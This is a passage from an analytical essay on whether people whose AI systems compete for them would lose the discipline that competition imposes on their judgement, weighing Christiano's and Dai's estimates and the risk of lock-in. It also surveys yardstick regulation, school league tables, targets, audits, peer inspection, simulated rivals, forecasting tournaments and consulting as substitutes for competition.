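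An AI-buffered person would probably not lose the motive altogether, because people also want respect for its own sake. Hardly any academics stop publishing after they get tenure, though their salaries are safe. She would still want friends and admirers, which an AI can't simply buy for her. If status no longer brought wealth, people might even speak more freely, since they could not lose their jobs over an unpopular opinion.

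But people win respect for whatever their audience admires. Scientists admire results that others can check, so a scientist who wants their respect has a reason to be careful. In Bob's community, people might win respect by defending its false beliefs with the most passion. Today, a lawyer who repeats a fashionable mistake about tax may give bad advice and lose a client. Once AI systems advised all the clients, she could keep repeating it, and her friends might keep admiring her for it. Protection could therefore leave people with plenty of motive to talk while removing a penalty for talking nonsense. Dai's comparison with fashion seems most apt in this situation.

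The third premise is too strong. Some protected public bodies decide well, Italian officials bought cheaper computers without facing any rival, and an AI could tell its owner about her errors more clearly than a market does. The argument still works with a weaker premise, that the people who most need a substitute for competition will not choose one. Alice, for example, doesn't want to think about the question, and Bob's neighbours already believe they are right.

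Christiano had a similar concern. He wrote that a careful person would look for choices that would have made her lose ground in open competition, and then consider whether she still endorsed them. She might decide, for example, that her plan to give away half her fortune was worth falling behind for. But Christiano feared that most people are not careful enough to do this unprompted, and would benefit if something forced them to stay honest with themselves.

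### How long the errors would last

Dai thought that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Some people might never abandon a bad idea, and others might fall for one and then ask their AIs to make it permanent. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 20 percent, half from easy failures, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and half from hard ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the loss from easy failures, but he didn't expect it to help with most of the hard ones.

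On Christiano's figures, competition would save about 5 percent of the future's value, and about 15 percent would be lost anyway. He could therefore consistently favour decoupling if he thought unrestrained competition would damage people's thinking enough to lose more than 5 percent. Dai's figure implies a much larger problem, but Dai did not estimate how much of it competition would prevent. If competition prevented a tenth of a 50 percent loss, it would again save 5 percent, and Christiano and Dai could agree about the value of competition while disagreeing greatly about how well people think.

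These are guesses, and neither of them showed how he reached his figure. Even so, Christiano rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment as alignment did.

Dai thought Christiano's low figures implied that almost everyone would eventually "snap out of" their bad ideas, and asked what would make them do it. One possible answer is that failure would force them to. Christiano considered the suggestion that Communist China changed course only because it was failing to meet basic material needs. If so, a society whose AI systems kept everyone fed might never have to change. He saw little evidence for this. He also noted that violence and insecure property often played an essential part where societies have slid back badly, and that there would be much less of either in a world that had decoupled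 competition from deliberation.

Christiano thought the main danger among the easy failures was lock-in, or making a view permanent before finding out it is mistaken. A man might instruct his AI to spend his fortune on monuments to his sect forever, and to ignore him if he ever changes his mind. An aligned AI might well agree, since this is what he wants now.

Suppose that each year 5 percent of the people who hold a certain bad idea abandon it, while 2 percent lock it in. Eventually 2/7 of the original group, or 29 percent, will have locked it in. If nobody can lock anything in for the first 50 years, only 8 percent will still hold the idea by then, and about 2 percent of the original group will end up locking it in. Temporary limits on binding commitments are attractive for this reason, and Christiano was inclined to support them even though he called them paternalistic. But the benefit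 depends on the 5 percent abandonment rate, which Dai doubted. If nobody abandons the idea unprompted, everyone who holds it will eventually lock it in, and the limits will only delay this.

People could lock in their own mistakes one at a time, with nobody forcing them. Lock-in is usually discussed as something a totalitarian government might impose, but Christiano thought that this was a small part of the risk and that a global democracy would not clearly do better.

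Some kinds of bad judgement would be easier to correct than others. Alice doesn't mind what happens to her resources, so she has no reason to refuse a neighbour who asks to use them for something worthwhile. Bob's community would be harder to correct, because its members care about their project and would refuse the neighbour. Charlie's mistakes could destroy more than he owns, so they would matter even if he were poor.

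The fourth premise also assumes that competition would otherwise have weakened bad aims, which isn't always true. Hanson described in an interview a British court ruling of the late 1800s against foundations that mainly reinvest their money to grow at market rates. People feared control by "the dead hand of the past". Without such limits, a fund that kept reinvesting could outgrow everyone who spends. If it earned 5 percent a year while the economy grew by 3 percent, its share of the world's wealth would double about every 36 years, and a fund that began with a thousandth of that wealth would own about 3 percent after 180 years.

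Hanson regrets the ruling because he thinks such foundations would make capitalism take more account of the distant future. But the founder of such a fund could be wrong, and the fund would still grow larger the more strictly its trustees followed the instructions to keep reinvesting, so competition would spread a locked-in mistake.

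## What has kept protected actors competent without rivals

Some services work best as monopolies, and some disasters are so rare that nobody can learn to prevent them by trial and error. Governments, industries and armed forces have therefore had to keep people competent even when no rival would replace them if they failed. They have done this through practices that provide some of the comparison, motive or feedback that competition would. People whose AI competes for them could borrow several of these practices, but their inventors designed them for organisations that someone else had the right to supervise.

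### Monopolies that set each other's prices

Water companies in different cities don't compete for customers, but a regulator can make each company's income depend on the other's performance. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed that a monopoly's price should depend on the costs of identical firms. For example, if three utilities sell the same product, each could be allowed to charge the average cost of the other two.

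| Utility | Cost per unit | Price it may charge | Profit per unit | Price after C cuts its cost to $11 | Profit per unit after C's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $13 | $3 | $11.50 | $1.50 |
| B | $12 | $12 | $0 | $10.50 | −$1.50 |
| C | $14 | $11 | −$3 | $11 | $0 |

When C cuts its cost from $14 to $11, its price stays the same, so it keeps the whole $3. A and B have to charge less, and B loses money until it cuts its costs too. Under cost-plus regulation, C would have kept nothing. If the regulator had averaged all three companies' costs, C's saving would have lowered its own price by $1, and it would have kept only $2.

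The scheme also gives each company a reason to stop economising at the right point. Let *R*(*c*) be what a company must spend to bring its unit cost down to *c*. If it sells *q* units at a price *p* that depends only on the others, its profit is

(*p* − *c*)*q* − *R*(*c*)

This is highest when −*R*′(*c*) = *q*, so the last dollar spent on cutting costs saves one dollar. Shleifer showed that every firm would then choose the level of cost reduction that is best for society.

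This result depends on the companies being similar and not cooperating. If C serves mountain villages and can't get its costs below $14, it will lose money however well its managers decide. If all three agree to let their costs rise to $14, each may charge $14. A gives up its profit, but none of them makes a loss, and the customers pay for the waste. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) report in *Yardstick competition* that the British authorities blocked two proposed mergers with South West Water in 1996, on the principle that the regulator shouldn't lose companies it needed for comparisons.

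Managers often claim that nobody else is in their position, as American power companies did about their coal. In *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation*, Pollitt (2026) recalls a manager who insisted that his company had no relevant peers. When a statistical analysis identified one, the manager admitted that the company was already comparing itself with that firm.

### How well yardsticks have worked

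America's Medicare pays hospitals in a similar way. It sets a fixed fee for each patient's diagnosis, based on what comparable hospitals spent on such patients the year before, and a hospital that spends less keeps the difference. According to Canoy and colleagues, the average stay fell from 10.6 days in 1980 to 8.1 days in 1993, and studies found no systematic harm to patients' health. Some of the saving was only apparent, because patients finished recovering in nursing homes or at home. The figures also compare hospitals with their own past, so other changes in medicine could explain part of the fall.

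Japanese railways offer a better comparison, but the result is less encouraging. Large private railways came under yardstick regulation, while small ones stayed under traditional regulation. Productivity rose in both groups after 1997. *Yardstick regulation and the operators' productivity of railway industry in Japan* (Mizutani and Usami, 2016) found no clear evidence that yardstick regulation had made a difference.

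The Dutch regulated their electricity networks for a quarter of a century by comparing the companies that ran them. In 2000 the regulator scored 19 local companies against the best performers and told most of them to remove all their measured inefficiency within three years. The companies responded with about 300 court cases, even though they were publicly owned. The regulator then switched to a gentler method based on average costs across the industry.

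Nillesen and Pollitt estimate in *Incentive regulation and distribution network performance* that incentive regulation saved €4.0 billion between 2000 and 2024, or €451 per connection. Productivity rose by 2.6 percent a year until 2016, then fell by 4.1 percent a year as the companies expanded their networks for renewable energy and electric cars. The estimated saving depends on a guess about what would have happened without this regulation. Pollitt also notes that the early falls in average cost came largely from a lower permitted return for investors, which is unrelated to how well the companies made decisions.

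In February 2026 the regulator, ACM, dropped the yardstick for 2027 to 2031. In those years, each company's income will in principle equal its own costs. ACM's *Methodebesluit distributiesysteembeheerders elektriciteit 2027-2031* (2026) gives two main reasons: past costs have become a poor guide to future ones, and strong pressure to save can discourage investment. The Netherlands may need to invest between €136 billion and €253 billion in its electricity grid by 2040, and the shortage of capacity already costs society an estimated €10 billion to €40 billion a year. ACM will check the companies' spending more closely and refuse to let them pass on unnecessary costs. American state commissions had the same power but struggled to recognise imprudent spending.

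A yardstick is therefore most useful when many similar organisations do the same measurable job year after year. An AI-buffered person might compare how accurately she and her neighbours predict the results of their charitable projects, if the projects are similar. The comparison will give her little help with a choice nobody has faced before. And if all her neighbours have grown careless, she can match their average without judging well.

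### What happened when Wales stopped ranking its schools

Comparison can work even if no money depends on it directly. From 1992 to 2001 the government published the exam results of every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the results, while England continued. The two countries kept much the same curriculum, inspections and GCSE exams at 16.

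Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared pupils' results before and after the change. Welsh results fell by 1.92 GCSE grades per pupil relative to English ones, or about one grade in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points. Newspapers ranked schools by the second measure, so schools had much more reason to manipulate it than the first. The published article confirms the main finding.

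The worst schools had the most to fear from publication, and schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. Results fell whether or not a school had close competitors. This suggests that embarrassment, or attention from the authorities, partly replaced the threat of losing pupils to a rival. Results in English and Welsh schools may have diverged after 2001 for other reasons, and exam results don't show whether Welsh teachers used their freedom to teach something more valuable. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* credits the research with contributing to the policy's reversal in 2011.

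A small prize can strengthen the effect. In an Israeli experiment with 62 secondary schools, the most improved schools won bonuses worth 1 or 2 percent of teachers' pay. Victor Lavy found gains on four of five measures, but no improvement in the dropout rate. Rankings also pull effort away from whatever they don't measure. When Britain began to fund universities based on research quality, about 40 percent of department heads in one survey said teaching had suffered.

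An AI could easily compile a league table comparing its owner's judgement with her friends', but everyone in it would have to agree to be included. Schools in Cardiff could still publicise their results after league tables ended, and 12 of the 17 that Burgess and colleagues checked did so. The other five had significantly worse results than the local average. Bob's neighbours would probably also keep their results to themselves.

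### Targets with penalties

Unlike a league table, which relies on the public to react, a target can carry its own penalty. The English health service set a maximum wait for planned operations of 18 months in 2000, then lowered it to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a British health economics institute. Hospital managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs, and critics called the system "targets and terror".

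Scotland had a similar health service but didn't adopt this system. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the share of patients on waiting lists in each country who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months. The English share fell relative to the Scottish one in both the published and unpublished records, though the figures differed. Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, cites good evidence that a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments substantially reduced deaths. England introduced other measures at the same time, so the targets may not explain all of the improvement.

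Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some managers met their targets without improving care. Some hospitals left patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the clock started only when the patient came in. Some ambulance services altered their records so that slow responses appeared to meet an eight-minute limit. An eye hospital in Bristol delayed follow-up appointments to shorten the wait for first appointments, because only first appointments counted towards a target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years.

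Researchers looked for wider damage to English patients' care and found none, so these cases may have been exceptions. They still resemble the 1990s, when hospitals competed on price and neglected care that buyers couldn't see. A minister who replaces the market with a target chooses what is measured, but managers still have a reason to neglect whatever isn't.

### Audits, and who pays for them

Managers find it harder to prepare for random inspections. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing which municipalities to audit by public lottery. Because the choice was random, the audited municipalities should otherwise have been much like the rest. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan reported in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent. Audits also made legal action against corrupt mayors about 20 percent more likely, and the researchers concluded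 that fear of prosecution mattered more than fear of losing votes.

This is good evidence about dishonesty but weaker evidence about carelessness, because a mayor can choose to take fewer bribes, while an official who overpays for computers out of ignorance may need someone to point out the cheaper ones.

Auditors also need a reason to tell the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client, just as a New York garage risked losing customers if it failed dirty cars. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for one air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

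Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in a study published in 2013. In a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid a bonus for accuracy. Auditors in this group became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most, because the same auditors received all of them.

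The same arrangement could help someone whose AI competes for her. If she chooses and pays whoever reviews her judgement, she can replace a blunt reviewer with a flattering one. She might instead join a group that pays reviewers from a fund all members contribute to, assigns them to members at random, and has a second reviewer repeat some of the checks.

A penalty would be harder to arrange, because nobody can dismiss her from running her own life. She could agree to lose something if she ignores her reviewer. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a similar idea on smokers in the Philippines, who could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to quit, but only 11 percent of them signed up. The threat might be weaker still for someone whose AI could quickly earn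 the money back, so she would have to stake something the AI can't replace, such as her standing among her friends.

### Inspection by people who share the danger

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities saw that one badly run reactor could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. Joseph Rees wrote about the institute in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

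The inspectors explain what a plant is doing wrong and how better plants do it. They also grade each plant. The grades are not public, but at an annual meeting the institute's president showed the chief executives how they had all done, so an executive's low grade was seen by the peers who best understood what it meant.

Sudden automatic shutdowns, which often follow an equipment fault or an operator's mistake, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The institute's effect is hard to isolate because every American plant belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the government had also tightened its rules after the accident. Peer pressure alone was sometimes not enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The plant's senior executives left only after the government closed it in 1987, having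 learned that operators had been sleeping on duty.

The utilities inspected each other because one member's mistake would hurt them all. Some people whose AI competes for them would be in a similar position. Charlie might build a dangerous AI, so his neighbours have good reason to inspect him and insist that he improve. Alice's neighbours would lose nothing they owned if she wasted her fortune, so they have much less reason to examine her thinking.

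### Practising against a pretend rival

Armed forces may go decades without fighting their rivals. The US Navy's fighter crews entered the Vietnam War with little training in close combat and did worse than the Navy expected. In 1969 it opened Topgun, a school where crews fought instructors who flew small, agile aircraft and copied North Vietnamese tactics. After each flight, the instructors went through every mistake with the crew. Graduates then returned to their squadrons to teach others.

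Before a long bombing pause began in 1968, Navy crews shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. After fighting resumed, the ratio was about 12.5. The Air Force had no school like Topgun at the time, and its ratio stayed at around two. But the Navy's second figure comes from only about 25 victories and two losses, so two more losses would have halved it. The Navy also had better missiles by then, and its crews faced older aircraft more often than Air Force crews did. Topgun probably helped a great deal, but we can't tell from these ratios how much.

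Airline pilots need practice for the opposite reason, because an autopilot does most of their flying and usually does it well. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

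The sample was small, and the study didn't follow pilots over time. But it suggests that someone whose AI competes for her shouldn't practise only the visible steps of a task. If she occasionally buys a house without help, she will remember how to do the paperwork, but she may still not notice when her AI has misunderstood what she wants. She would get more from exercises in which she has to find a mistake the AI has deliberately made. She would also have to agree to these exercises while everything is going well and they seem unnecessary.

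### Keeping score of forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of events whose outcome will soon be known, such as a government falling before June. The organisers score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The forecaster with the lowest average score wins.

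This rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70 percent likely. If she reports 70 percent, she can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If she exaggerates and reports 90 percent, her expected score is 0.25. Unlike stock analysts, a tournament forecaster whose only aim is a good score can't gain by publishing forecasts she doesn't believe.

People can become better forecasters even when their living doesn't depend on it. From 2011 to 2015, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a team in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded. They randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different conditions, and the volunteers received a small payment that didn't depend on their accuracy. Less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years, and working in teams also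 helped. The researchers put the best 2 percent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. These people stayed well ahead in later years, which suggests that their first success wasn't mostly luck.

But the volunteers had chosen to spend their evenings forecasting, and the questions all had clear answers within about a year. Later results show how much it matters that answers come quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity over the coming century, and also asked them some short-term questions. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.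 People who thought human extinction fairly likely were also about as accurate as people who thought it very unlikely, so nobody could use their short-term scores to tell whose forecasts for the century to believe.

### Showing people what to do

Many protected organisations may do badly because nobody has shown them how to do better. Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues tested this on large textile firms near Mumbai and published the results in 2013. Tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family with senior jobs, so well-run firms didn't grow enough to drive out badly run ones. Many plants kept no record of why their looms broke down, and yarn lay rotting in unlabelled piles.

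Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. At 14 plants, chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help fix the problems. Those plants raised their use of 38 standard practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points at the six plants that got only the diagnosis. Their productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The researchers estimated that profits rose by about $300,000 a year per plant, while the consultants would normally have charged $250,000.

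The owners had passed up a large profit that would have been entirely theirs, so a lack of motive is unlikely to explain why they hadn't adopted the practices. Many had never heard of them or didn't believe they would help. When the researchers returned about eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. The plants still did better than the Indian and Pakistani factories in Leibenstein's account, whose managers soon went back to the old methods.

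This trial is encouraging for people like Bob's neighbours, since an AI can give patient advice far more cheaply than a consultant. But Bob's neighbours may refuse the AI's advice, whereas the owners had agreed to let the consultants in and could tell the advice was good once they saw less waste on the factory floor.

### Safeguards for people whose AI competes for them

Christiano suggested three safeguards in the essay that proposed decoupling, but described each in only a sentence or two. Nobody has tested these safeguards on people whose AI competes for them, because no such people exist yet.

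The first is to allow competition where losing does little harm. For example, states could compete to be the best place to live instead of fighting wars. If people can easily move, a government that closes good schools will lose residents and learn of its mistake. This should work for what residents notice in daily life. It would do less for Bob's community, because those who doubted its beliefs would probably leave first, as demanding customers do in Hirschman's lazy monopoly.

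Christiano also suggested temporary restrictions that would end once people had shown a reasonably high level of competence. Someone might have to wait and pass a test before giving their AI an instruction they could never withdraw. States already require pilots and surgeons to pass tests, and their examiners can agree on what counts as a safe landing or a clean incision. A test for someone who wants to commit a fortune forever could check whether they understand the relevant facts and can state the best objections to their plan. But if examiners also judged whether the plan was worthwhile, the person could pass only by agreeing with them.

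He also suggested that a careful person would look for choices that would make her fall behind in open competition, and then ask whether she still endorsed them. An AI could do the searching. Suppose it finds that she would fall behind because she refuses an effective vaccine over a rumour and because she spends a day each week with her elderly father. Refusing the vaccine is a factual mistake, which the AI can explain, but the time with her father may be one of the best things she does. The check would identify both choices without distinguishing the mistake from the good choice. It would also miss any error that didn't make her fall behind, such as a pointless wish to own as much as possible.

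Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched tools to help people judge whom to trust. With a few clicks, someone could look up the "epistemic track record" of any person or organisation and trace a claim back to its source. Other tools would help people reflect on their values, or warn them in real time before they did something they might regret. These are only sketches, without results.

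Comparing advisers by their track records takes many questions with settled answers. Suppose one adviser is right 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent. Each would have to answer about 180 questions before the gap between them was twice its standard error. Someone who forecasts often could answer that many in a few years, but someone who advises on what purpose a fortune should serve may never give an answer that everyone agrees was right or wrong.

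Forethought also warns that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically. Because it is often hard to say what counts as good reasoning, people might trust a bad tool too much or a good one too little. A commenter on the article thought that most of the work may be getting people to want accuracy, which none of these tools would do for Alice.

### Somebody has to set the standard

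Every practice above depends on a standard that someone chose before measuring anyone's performance.

| Practice | What counts as doing well | Who decides this |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick competition | Low cost for a given service | The regulator |
| School league tables | Exam grades | Exam boards and the education ministry |
| Waiting-time targets | Few patients waiting too long | Health ministers |
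| Random audits in Brazil | Lawful spending | The federal government |
| Peer inspection of reactors | Safe, reliable operation | The industry and its regulator |
| Topgun | Shooting down the opponent and surviving | The Navy |
| Forecasting tournaments | Probabilities close to what happened | The people who write the questions |
| Consulting in Indian factories | Better cloth with less waste | The owners, with consultants' advice |

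Independent central banks likewise work towards an aim set by a government or by law. People may dispute whether a standard is the right one, as Welsh ministers did about league tables, but they can usually agree on whether a school has met it. When a decision is about ends, people disagree about the standard itself. One neighbour thinks a fortune should relieve suffering, another that it should glorify God, and a third that it should preserve wild places, so an inspector could not grade all three without first taking a side.

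A reviewer could avoid taking sides by judging only how people reach their conclusions. Similarly, courts reviewing a public official's decision often ask whether the official considered the relevant facts and heard the people affected, without asking whether the court would have decided the same way. The reviewer of a person whose AI competes for her could ask whether she had checked her factual beliefs and listened to intelligent people who disagree with her.

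AI systems could also run a test that doesn't require agreement on the right answer. Suppose 200 people with similar views are deciding how to use their fortunes. Their AIs present the same arguments to everyone, but in reverse order for half of them. If 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other endorse the same project, the order decided the matter for many of them, and they all have reason to wait before committing. If the figures are 70 and 69 percent, the order made little difference, though the arguments might still have misled both groups.

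People can meet standards for reasoning without reasoning well, much as Bevan and Hood found that hospitals gamed their targets. Bob's neighbours could list every objection to their project each year without taking any seriously. They might also reject the reviewer's idea of good reasoning, since they disagree with outsiders partly about what counts as evidence.

If the standard were binding, people would also have a reason to fight over who sets it. An examiner who decides when people may commit their fortunes has great power over the future, so every rich sect and government would want to choose the examiner. Their AIs would lobby, bargain and persuade for them, which is the kind of competition that decoupling was supposed to keep out of people's thinking. People would have less reason to fight over a voluntary standard, but it would mostly attract those who already wanted to be careful.
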